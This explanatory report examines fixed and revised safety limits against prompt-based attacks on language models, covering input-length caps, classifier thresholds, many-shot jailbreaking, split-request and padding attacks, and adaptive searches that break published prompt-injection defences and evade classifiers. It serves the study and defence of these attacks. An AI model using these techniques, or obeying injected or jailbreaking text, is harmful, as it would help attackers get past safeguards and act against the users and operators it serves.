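# Fixed and Revised Safety Limits for AI Systems Under Changing Prompt-Based Attacks

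## What are prompt-based attacks, and what is a safety limit?

A large language model is an AI system that takes in text and produces text in response. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do many tools that summarise email, write software or sort job applications. A prompt-based attack tries to make such a model misbehave through the text it receives. The attacker only needs a way to get text into the model's input, not access to the computers it runs on.

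Developers' safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, restricting who may use it and capping how much each user may send. Developers and regulators also set safety limits, which are stated values that a system must reach, or must not exceed, to count as adequately protected. Attackers keep changing their methods, so a limit that was adequate when it was set may be too weak a year later.

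### Instructions and data in one stream

Software splits incoming text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, appends it, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the reply is complete. The user's question is often a small part of the input. The company that runs the service usually puts a system prompt before it, with standing instructions on tone or subjects to avoid. The input also includes the earlier conversation, which is added again at each turn, and any web pages, emails or files the task needs.

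All of this must fit in the context window, the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. The model's reply also counts toward the limit, according to Anthropic's technical guide *Context windows*. Earlier turns stay in the window, so a long conversation gradually fills it. At the start of 2023, a window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has a window of a million tokens. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output.

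Inside the context window, nothing firmly separates instructions from data. Each token enters the model as an embedding, a list of numbers representing it. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a conventional model uses the same embedding for a token wherever it occurs. The word "delete" therefore gets the same numbers in a user's instruction as in an email the user wants summarised, and the model has to infer from context which words to act on. Developers add special marker tokens and explanatory sentences to show the difference, but these are only hints within the same stream of tokens. In earlier experiments by some of the same researchers, none of the models tested reliably separated instructions from data.

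Databases once had a similar fault that let an attacker type a command into a web form and have the database run it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, draws that comparison in its catalogue of attacks on AI. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the comparison dangerous. David C argues that the database fault was cured by a way of submitting queries that never runs a user's input as a command, but that language models may never have such a cure because they don't separate commands from content internally.

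Zverev and colleagues tried to build that division into the model. Their method groups the numbers in each data token's embedding into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so the same word enters the model in a different form depending on whether it is part of an instruction or data. After ordinary fine-tuning with no attack examples, the average attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that get the forbidden result) fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one collection of hidden-instruction tests and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. These are real improvements, but they fall far short of stopping the attacks. The method also requires the application to label data beforehand, which an email program can do but a general chatbot often cannot, because its users paste in documents and questions together.

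### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards should block. Suppose a bookshop's chatbot is told never to reveal how a novel ends. It refuses a customer who asks directly, but another customer jailbreaks it by claiming to be proofreading the last chapter, and it gives the ending away. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on a whole class of forbidden requests, as this claim would if it got the chatbot to reveal the ending of nearly every novel in the shop.

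In prompt injection, instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page, make it act against its user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs. One candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview, and the model follows that instruction as though the recruiter had written it. The recruiter is the victim here, whereas in the bookshop example the user was the attacker. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI security, complained that people often mix up the two terms. NIST uses "prompt injection" more widely, to include users who override a system prompt, and calls the CV kind "indirect". The difference matters for safety limits because a cap on what users may type doesn't stop an instruction hidden in a web page.

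Developers give universal jailbreaks particular attention. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that a complex process such as making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and that a novice needs detailed, correct answers at nearly all of them but can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper includes an illustrative calculation in which the steps are independent and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This figure is so low largely because the steps are assumed to be independent, whereas with a universal jailbreak, success at one step makes success at the next far more likely.

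Definitions of "universal" vary. Sharma and colleagues reserve the word for a technique that reliably draws detailed answers to the vast majority of queries in one domain. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, applies it when the same added text works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. A technique that worked on half the questions in a field might count as universal only under the CNAS definition. The label matters in disputes, such as in June 2026, when Anthropic described a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 as narrow and non-universal.

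### Caps, settings and bars

"Limit" can mean a cap on what a user may send, a setting inside a safeguard, or the standard a system must meet before release.

An input cap limits input length, turns or attempts. In early 2023, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day for the chatbot in its Bing search engine, because very long sessions could confuse the model. A turn is one question and its reply. About a week later Microsoft raised the limits to 6 and 60, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Okemwa (2023), in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, reported that they had reached 30 and 300 by June. Microsoft was more worried about rude and wandering replies than about attackers, but anyone who caps input has to estimate how many users the cap will cut off. By Microsoft's count,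 only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. By contrast, Anthropic looked for a remedy for many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that relies on very long prompts, that would let users keep their long inputs.

An input cap, in this sense, is a limit lower than the model's context window that someone sets for safety. The context window is how much text the model can handle.

A classifier is a separate model that scores inputs or outputs for harm and blocks those that reach a threshold set by whoever runs the safeguard. Google lets its customers make part of that choice. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who build on its Gemini models, lists four levels, from "off" to "block most", for each of five categories of content, including jailbreak attempts. These filters are off by default in recent models because Google considers the models' own behaviour sufficient for most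 uses. Developers cannot adjust the built-in protections against a few core harms, such as danger to children. The levels are based on how likely content is to be unsafe, not on how severe the harm would be, so a filter can block content that is probably unsafe but only mildly harmful while allowing content that is less likely to be unsafe but could cause serious harm.

In the fictional example below, a classifier receives 1,000 requests, of which 20 are attacks and 980 are harmless. It gives each one a score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier blocks.

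| Block at or above | Attacks blocked | Attacks missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 3 | 49 |
| 0.3 | 19 | 1 | 196 |

Lowering the blocking score from 0.7 to 0.5 catches three more attacks and blocks 39 more harmless requests. Lowering it further to 0.3 catches two more attacks and blocks another 147 harmless requests. Because attacks are rare, most of the requests the classifier blocks at 0.5 are harmless (49 of 66). Engineers plot such results as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless requests blocked.

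If attackers learn to word their requests so that every attack scores 0.2 lower, a classifier that still blocks at 0.5 will miss 6 attacks instead of 3. To get back to 3, its operator has to lower the threshold to 0.3, which raises the number of false positives from 49 to 196.

Sharma and colleagues faced this trade-off when they set strict thresholds on their prototype for a contest in which outsiders tried to break it. The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's public website. For a later version, they first capped false positives, for example at 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on one set of multi-turn conversations, and then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those caps. That version, which covered chemical weapons, added 0.38 percentage points to refusals. Better training had also improved the trade-off itself. A system built with the improved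 method to cover the prototype's subject matter refused about 1.74% of traffic and let fewer of the contest's attacks through, though the contestants had not aimed those attacks at it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a two-stage successor, which sends an exchange to a second classifier for closer examination if its score on a first check exceeds a threshold.

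An adequacy bar is a test result or level of resistance that a system must reach before its developer may release it. The contest run by Sharma and colleagues shows what such a bar could look like. The system would have failed if a single jailbreak had drawn answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, for up to $15,000 per report, and none of their 113 reports met that condition. Nine reports got answers to more than six questions at half detail, so the system would have failed under a bar set at six. No report got answers to more than five questions at full detail.

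### Limits over time

A hypothetical rule might let a company release a model only if a skilled team fails to find a universal jailbreak in 40 hours of trying. A regulator could treat the 40-hour figure in any of four ways.

- As a fixed limit, it stays at 40 hours until someone rewrites the rule itself.
- Under scheduled review, the regulator reconsiders it at set dates, say every January, whatever has happened in between.
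- Under event-triggered review, the regulator reconsiders it when a defined event occurs, such as a severe jailbreak of a model that had passed.
- With a relative threshold, the rule drops the 40 hours and refers to a moving comparison. It might require that a jailbroken model give no more dangerous help than other available tools already do.

A single scheme can combine scheduled reviews, assessments triggered by new reports, and relative thresholds. CNAS wants US agencies to meet developers every month to judge whether attackers or defenders are ahead, which would suit scheduled review. It also proposes a standing process to reproduce and grade each newly reported jailbreak. The grade would depend partly on a relative measure, whether the jailbreak gives access to severe harms otherwise out of reach. A relative threshold can change without anyone deciding to change it, because the same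 wording permits more if freely available tools become more dangerous.

A safety limit combines a goal, a test and a pass mark, and a regulator can fix or revise each one separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes an evaluation with eight target questions, instead of the ten in the 2025 contest, but keeps the half-detail standard and the goal of stopping universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful contestants had mainly exploited the grading, for example with very long replies that collected points through volume. A regulator could respond by changing the scoring and keeping the pass mark. If the regulator widened the goal to include narrow jailbreaks, passing the old test would be weak evidence that a system met the new goal, however strict the pass mark.

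The contest result holds for the people who took part, the prizes they were offered and the techniques they had before the paper appeared in January 2025. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their contestants were only a subset of possible adversaries, that payment at half detail gave them little reason to look for stronger attacks, and that new strategies would emerge. Any claim that a safety limit is adequate therefore needs to include which attackers it is adequate against and on what date.

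## Does a cap on input length stop attacks, and for how long?

The simplest input cap rejects any request with more than a set number of tokens. It stops an attack only if the attack needs more text than the cap allows. Many-shot jailbreaking, a well-studied attack, needs a lot of text, so a low enough cap blocks it. But it needs less when attackers find better techniques, and many other attacks fit in a paragraph.

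### Many-shot jailbreaking

Language models can pick up a task from examples in their input. If a user enters ten English words with their French translations and then an eleventh English word, the model will usually supply the French without being retrained. Researchers call this in-context learning and each example a "shot". Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic made public in April 2024, uses the same ability to bring out bad behaviour. The attacker writes a long fake dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and puts the real question at the end.

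Anthropic's researchers ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. Their requests covered violent and hateful content, deception, discrimination, and regulated subjects such as drugs and gambling. The attack didn't work at all with 5 examples but worked consistently with 256. Harmful answers were still becoming more frequent when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. The researchers also asked Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B questions about malign personality traits, and about 128 examples were enough to make all five give the harmful answers.

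The examples didn't have to match the subject of the real question. When the researchers asked for deceptive content, examples from a wide range of other subjects worked about as well as examples of deception, but examples that were all about discrimination failed.

A success rate shows little while an attack is still failing almost every time, so the researchers also measured P, the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer. They took its negative logarithm, which is large when the answer is very unlikely and reaches zero when the answer is certain. Averaged over many questions, this measure of resistance followed a power law in the number of examples, n:

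average of −log P = C·n^(−α) + K

C sets how much resistance the model starts with, and α sets how fast further examples reduce it. K is the resistance that remains no matter how many examples the attacker adds. If K is zero, the formula is a straight line on logarithmic axes, where C sets the line's height and α sets its slope.

The researchers found the same kind of curve when they gave models examples of harmless tasks, such as trivia and commonsense questions. They took this as evidence that the attack works through ordinary in-context learning. If so, the attack would be hard to remove without damaging an ability users value. This would also explain why larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to need fewer examples, since larger models are often better at learning from their input.

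The researchers then tried to train the model to resist the attack. Ordinary safety training raised C but didn't reduce α. Training on the attack itself, with harmless answers in place of harmful ones, had the same result. The trained model started out less likely to give a harmful answer, but each further example increased that likelihood as fast as before, so the attack still worked with a longer prompt. The researchers accepted that this training might be enough for a model with a short context window, because the longer prompt might not fit. They also found that adding another known jailbreak to the examples made the attack work at shorter lengths.

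In one test, researchers placed a written warning about jailbreaks before and after the incoming text, which reduced the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. The attack prompts each contained 205 examples and asked for deceptive content. Placing examples of refusals at the start instead reduced the rate only to 54%. The researchers had not yet measured how the warning affected ordinary use, and the 2% is weak evidence about attackers who would rewrite their prompts to counter the warning.

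One of the researchers later helped to show that training can change the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on about 4,000 conversations. Some contained attacks of up to 65 examples, whereas Anthropic had trained on attacks of no more than ten, which may explain part of the difference. They also tested a defense in which the service strips out the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, so the attacker has to invent substitutes. Training flattened the slope, often completely. At 48 examples, about the most that fit in the context window they used, the trained model gave almost no jailbroken answers, and it refused fewer harmless requests than it had before training. On one set of questions, they estimated that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, about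 four times what the window could hold.

Recent models differ widely in how well they resist long attack prompts. *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) tested a 256-example attack for comparison and found average success rates of 68.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2.5% on both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.5, and zero on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Anthropic's model was the most vulnerable of the five, although Anthropic had published the attack well before releasing the model. The models with low attack success rates accepted very long prompts and still resisted, so their developers had found some protection other than a short cap.

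### Calculating a cap from the power law

A developer who knows C and α can calculate how many examples are safe to allow. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that each example takes 100 tokens, that K is zero, and that natural logarithms give

−ln P = 40·n^(−0.5)

The developer wants to keep P below 1%, so −ln P must stay above ln 100, which is about 4.6. Then 40/√n must be above 4.6, so √n must be below 8.7 and n can be at most about 75. At 100 tokens each, the cap is 7,500 tokens.

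If someone finds a technique that halves C to 20, the same calculation gives a √n of 4.3 and an n of just under 19, so the safe cap falls to about 1,900 tokens.

| Prompt length (tokens) | P when C = 40 | P when C = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 4,000 | 0.2% | 4% |
| 7,500 | 1% | 10% |
| 70,000 | 22% | 47% |
| 1,000,000 | 67% | 82% |

If the developer leaves the cap at 7,500 tokens, the probability of a harmful answer at the cap rises from 1% to 10%. The model is unchanged, but the attacker now uses those tokens more effectively.

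The safe cap is proportional to C raised to the power 1/α. Here α is 0.5, so the cap varies with the square of C, and halving C divides the cap by four. If α were 0.25, halving C would divide it by sixteen. Training that doubles C lets the developer quadruple the cap. The formula gives a cap for a known attack on a given date, but it can't predict when attack techniques will next improve, so it doesn't show how long that cap will stay safe.

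The 1% is also optimistic. The power law describes an average of logarithms, which gives too little weight to the questions where the model is most vulnerable. If P is 10% for one question and 0.1% for another, averaging the logarithms gives 1%, but the plain average is about 5%. P also covers only one particular harmful answer, and a model could give an equally harmful answer in different words.

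### Filler text and uneven resistance

The calculation assumes that the harmful examples make the attack work and that the model's resistance falls steadily as text is added. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found reasons to doubt both assumptions. They tested models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, which anyone can download, on 50 clearly harmful questions. Their prompts ran up to 128,000 tokens, and they repeated each experiment five times with the examples in a different order each time.

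To separate the effect of length from that of the number of examples, they filled the same 128,000 tokens with about 128, 512 or 2,048 examples. Success depended mainly on length. They then replaced the harmful examples with harmless questions and answers, with a single repeated example, and with meaningless placeholder text. On the Llama models, harmless examples worked better than harmful ones at every length, and placeholder text worked at least as well as harmful examples. These results are probably the best experimental argument for a cap, because a filter that searches the prompt for harmful examples would find nothing in such an attack, while a length cap would still apply.

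However, attack success rose and fell as prompts got longer. When the prompt opened with a malicious instruction, success peaked at only 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, and rose again near the maximum length. With ordinary prose as filler, the early peak came at roughly 4,000 to 16,000 tokens for most of the models. A cap of 2,000 tokens would have prevented the late rise but not the peak at 512 to 1,024 tokens, and a cap low enough to prevent both would allow less than a page of text. Almost all of these results come from open models that newer ones have since replaced, so the exact lengths matter less than the uneven pattern.

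Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, also got uneven results from agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as web search. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful and harmless tasks. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length they tried. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, or to half its starting level according to the main text. But at 200,000 tokens Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete harmless tasks, so an attacker who got past its refusals would have gained little. Testers therefore can't assume the longest permitted input is the most dangerous, and need to try several lengths below the cap.

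### A theorem about prompt length

These experiments don't show whether better training could make a model safe against prompts of any length. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, training can't do this unless it removes the bad behaviour completely.

They treat a model as a mixture of two parts, one that behaves well and one that behaves badly. The badly behaved part has weight w in the mixture, so a well-trained model has a very small w. The proof needs three assumptions:

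- The weight w is greater than zero, so training has made the bad behaviour rare but hasn't removed it.
- The two parts are distinguishable. In text typical of the bad part, each further sentence favours that part over the good one by more than a fixed average amount, β.
- The bad part stays bad whatever the prompt. On a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), its average score is never above some negative number γ.

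Given these assumptions, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any margin ε the attacker chooses. Its length in sentences is

(1/β)·(log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which part of the mixture is producing the text. Each sentence in the style of the bad part makes that part a more likely source, which shifts the model's next words toward that style. After enough sentences, the model behaves almost as if the good part didn't exist, however small w was at the start.

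The necessary prompt can be very short. For models in the Llama family and behaviours such as agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/w at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, the prompt would need to be one to seven sentences long. When they tried such prompts on a chat version of Llama 2, the good behaviour broke down after roughly three sentences, close to their prediction. The estimates are rough because nobody can extract the bad part from a real model, so the researchers used a copy they had trained to behave badly as a stand-in.

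The logarithm also helps the attacker, because training that makes the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only about 6.9 to the sum in brackets. The attacker can overcome that by adding between a third of a sentence and one and a half sentences. The researchers also conjecture that safety training raises β, which would make the rare behaviour easier to bring out.

Wolf and colleagues suggest that limits on prompt length might protect a model in theory, since it takes longer prompts to break better-trained models. Their theorem doesn't prove that such a cap would work, because it gives a length that is enough for an attack to succeed but doesn't rule out shorter attacks. To certify a cap, a developer would need a proof that every attack below a certain length fails.

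A second theorem in the paper shows that an attacker who can send only short messages can still break the model over several turns. The attacker has to write more in total, because the model's well-behaved replies become part of the context and count as evidence for the good part. A cap would therefore have to cover the whole conversation to have much effect. Both theorems concern the model alone, and different proofs address whether a separate filter could block the result.

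### Attacks that fit under a cap

Some attacks, such as a single persuasive message, are so short that a length cap could not stop them without also blocking ordinary questions. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (June 2026) tested this technique and several other automated ones on three of Anthropic's recent models, using thousands of harmful requests. The single message succeeded on 3.1% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8, 0.7% to Claude Fable 5 and 9.5% to Claude Fable 5.1. The testers used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, so its higher figure may partly reflect a better attacker.

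Length caps also leave attackers free to try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. If the developer in the invented example wants to keep the total risk over 100 attempts at 1%, each attempt can have only a 0.01% chance of success, and with C at 40 the safe cap is again about 1,900 tokens. Allowing 100 attempts therefore lowers the safe cap as much as an attack technique twice as good would.

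Real attempts don't all have the same chance of success. If half of an attacker's questions have a 2% chance per attempt and the rest can never succeed, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each question will get answers to only about 43% of them. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) fitted power laws to results for an attack that submits variations of a request until one works. The fits have the same form as the many-shot law, but with attempts in place of examples. They cover models from the Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini families, but one of the Llama 3 models didn't follow the pattern. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the pattern is a clean power law. A developer can't safely estimate the risk of 10,000 attempts by extending a curve from the first hundred.

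Attackers who make many attempts can bring about a range of harmful actions even when nearly all the attempts fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which contestants made about 12,000 attempts to get Claude Opus 4.5 to carry out harmful actions by planting instructions in material it read. Only 0.5% succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 target actions. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts succeeded, covering all 37 actions. A cap on the length of users' messages would not have affected these attacks.

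An attacker can also spread a request over several turns. *ADVERSA* (2026) describes 15 automated conversations, five each with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round, so even a one-turn limit would not have stopped those three. The fourth, with GPT-5.2, came in the second round, after the attacker presented the request differently. Fifteen conversations are too few to rank the models.

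An attacker can also split a request across files or within a long document. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) cut each of 100 harmful requests into two, three or four fragments, none of which stated the whole request. They scattered the fragments through up to 64,000 tokens of other text and ended with a neutral question that required the model to combine them. For comparison, they also hid each request whole in the same text.

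| Average share of safe responses, 15 models | No filler | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request | 100% | 95% |
| Two fragments | 60% | 45% |
| Four fragments, with a missing link to infer | 52% | 40% |

Splitting a request in two, with no filler added, lowered the average share of safe responses by 40 percentage points. Adding filler to reach 64,000 tokens lowered it by another 15. A strict length cap would therefore have prevented only the smaller drop. The effect of length also varied widely between models. With two fragments, GPT-5.2 fell only from 87% to 82% as the text grew, while the open model GPT-oss-120b fell from 91% to 44%. One of the Qwen models improved from 57% to 69%. In a separate test, models could usually reassemble harmless requests that the researchers had split in the same way. Fu and colleagues concluded that models often work out what a harmful request is and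 then fail to refuse it.

### Filters that read less than the model

A classifier is often smaller than the model it protects and takes less compute to run, and its context window may be shorter. Suppose, in another invented case, that a model accepts 1,000,000 tokens and its classifier can process 8,000. If the classifier checks only the first 8,000 tokens of each input, it misses anything harmful that comes later.

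The operator could divide the input into 125 pieces and have the classifier check each one. But a request split up like those in Fu and colleagues' work might look harmless in every piece. False positives would also accumulate. If the classifier wrongly blocks one harmless piece in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it will block about 12% of harmless documents that fill the whole window. The operator could raise the blocking threshold, but the classifier would then miss more attacks.

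An input cap of 8,000 tokens would close the gap, because the classifier could process everything the model processes. This is a sounder reason for a cap than an estimate of how many examples an attacker needs, since better attack techniques don't change how much the classifier can process. The operator has to revise the cap only after replacing the model or the classifier. However, the cap doesn't make the classifier better at recognising attacks. It also has to cover the whole conversation and any attached files, not just the latest message.

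### Bing's turn limits and the growth of context windows

Microsoft's limits on Bing's chatbot in 2023 are a rare public record of a cap changing over time. Microsoft launched the chatbot with no limit on turns, then capped sessions at 5 turns and soon began to relax the cap. By March it allowed 10 turns per session and 120 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* reported a later increase to 20 turns per session and linked the increases to a tagging system Microsoft had added. The system helped the chatbot distinguish its own replies from search results and users' questions, which it had sometimes confused. By June, when Okemwa reported the limit of 30, the session cap had grown sixfold in under four months.

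Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) lists classifiers and standing instructions to the model as measures against misuse, and it presents the turn limits only as a remedy for "conversational drift". The limits would still have hindered attackers, because each new session started with an empty context, which prevented very long conversations, and the daily limit restricted the number of attempts per account. Microsoft required people to sign in before using the full service, which made the daily limit harder to evade.

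Microsoft could relax the cap because its engineers had reduced the confusion that made it necessary. A developer who uses a cap to stop attacks can't know when it is safe to relax it, because someone may find a better long attack even after the developer has blocked every known one.

Models now accept much longer inputs than in early 2023, when their 4,000-token windows acted as caps in themselves. In the invented example, an attacker with C at 40 would have had a 0.2% chance of success within that window. The longest windows grew about thirtyfold a year from mid-2023, according to *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. At that rate, with α at 0.5, a developer would have to multiply C by about 5.5 every year to keep a full window equally safe.

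That growth has since slowed. *The million token models*, a newsletter article, counts five leading models that offered a million tokens by early 2026 and mentions a claimed ten million for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. AINews' *Context Drought* blames a shortage of memory chips for keeping windows near a million tokens for two years. Higher prices discourage very long inputs on some services. In March 2026, Willison noted that Google charged more for prompts above 200,000 tokens on Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI above 272,000 on GPT-5.4, while Anthropic had just dropped its surcharge. Unlike a cap, a surcharge still lets an attacker who pays it send a long prompt.

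### The cost to legitimate users

At the newsletter's rate of about 15,000 pages to ten million tokens, the invented 7,500-token cap allows roughly 11 pages and the 1,900-token cap about 3. Neither cap would affect someone asking for a recipe. A lawyer couldn't compare two long contracts in one request, and splitting them up would prevent the model from processing a clause on page 5 together with one on page 300. Coding agents would reach the limit quickly because every file and test result they read takes up space in the context window.

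A fixed cap has also become more restrictive as models have improved. In June 2023 the standard version of GPT-4 accepted about 8,000 tokens, so a 7,500-token cap would have removed very little. The same cap on a million-token model removes more than 99% of the window. Not all of that space is useful, since Hadeliya and colleagues saw performance fall by more than half at 100,000 tokens on some models that accept a million or more. But models have been getting better at using long inputs. Epoch AI found that, on two tests, the input length at which the best models reach 80% accuracy rose more than 250-fold in nine months. It also expects long inputs to help models take in new knowledge after release, which a tight cap would hinder.

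Limiting the context window would be the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely, as Anthropic acknowledged in 2024. Anthropic preferred remedies that still allow long inputs, which makes sense for a general assistant or a coding tool but less so for a service with a narrow purpose. A shop's chatbot that answers questions about deliveries needs only a few hundred tokens from each customer, so its operator could cap the whole conversation at a few thousand without inconveniencing many people. The operator would still need other safeguards against short attacks, and a limit on attempts.

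## Do safeguards that pass a fixed test survive attackers who adapt?

Filters, safety training and added warnings can stop some short attacks that an input cap lets through. Developers usually judge these safeguards by a test score. A static test counts how many attacks from a set collected beforehand get past the safeguard. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees which attempts fail and changes method. Researchers who ran both tests on the same safeguards have usually found that a near-perfect static score doesn't reliably predict how well a safeguard will perform against an adaptive attacker.

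### Twelve published defences

The broadest comparison comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, released in October 2025 and later accepted at the USENIX Security 2026 conference. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences that other people had proposed. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences work in four ways:

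- Prompting defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording that an algorithm has tuned to prevent harmful replies.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are classifiers that screen text for attacks.
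- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. MELON, for example, runs an agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent takes the same action again, the instruction probably came from something it read.

In every attack Nasr and colleagues ran, the attacker proposed some text, scored how well it worked, used the best attempts to write new ones, and repeated the process. They used four search methods. Gradient methods use the model's internal numbers to calculate which token changes would make the forbidden output more likely. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for text that works. Evolutionary search has a language model rewrite the most promising attempts. The fourth method relied on people, who competed in an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

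The researchers picked the methods they thought most likely to work against each defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Reinforcement learning reached 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. Evolutionary search reached 96% against MetaSecAlign, compared with a reported 2% on a static test. PIGuard resisted better than the other filters, but the search succeeded in 71% of cases when PIGuard was protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached 76% without information about the defence and 95% when the attacking model was told how the defence worked. The contestants beat every challenge they faced. The researchers used different tests for different defences, so these percentages can't be used to rank all 12.

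### Spotlighting, from 1% to 99%

Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent handles messages, calendars and travel bookings. In each case, an attacker has planted an instruction in something the agent reads. AgentDojo's static attack is a single hand-written template that the tester fills in with the action the attacker wants. This attack succeeded in 1% of cases against MetaSecAlign 70B with Spotlighting. MetaSecAlign 70B is a version of Llama 3.3 already trained to resist prompt injection.

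For the adaptive attack, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new injections, eight at a time. They ran the agent on each one, and another model scored the result from 1 to 10. Gemini then received a selection of earlier attempts, with their scores and the agent's responses, and wrote eight more. The search found a working injection in 99% of cases, using up to 800 queries per case. Successful searches typically needed about 37 queries.

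| Model | Static attack, no added defence | Static attack, Spotlighting | Adaptive attack, no added defence | Adaptive attack, Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

The template's 1% success rate had little to do with Spotlighting. Without Spotlighting, the template succeeded in only 5% of cases on the same model. With it, the template still succeeded in 28% of cases on Gemini and the ordinary Llama. Under adaptive attack, Spotlighting made no useful difference on three of the four models.

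GPT-5 Mini is the exception, as Spotlighting appears to have cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would bring high success rates on this model too. The static test gave 0% with and without the defence, so it showed neither this possible benefit nor the defence's weakness on the other models.

### Why a static test overstates protection

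Suppose a safeguard blocks all 80 attacks in a test. If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)⁸⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3.7%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that p is lower, but only for future attacks that resemble the 80 in the test. Attackers drop whatever fails and send more of what works, so a wording that was one in a million during the search can make up all of an attacker's later messages. AgentDojo's static attack is a particularly narrow sample because the task changes while the template stays the same. A filter could score perfectly by learning to recognise the template.

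Developers can see public tests too, and many build their defences around known attack examples. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

An attacker can also target the safeguard and the model together. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences against prompt injection this way and got past each one more than half the time. One defence, a classifier trained to spot injections, flagged 61% of the original attacks on an agent built on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The researchers then searched for added text that would make the agent obey the injected instructions and the classifier score the input as harmless, and the detection rate fell to 1%.

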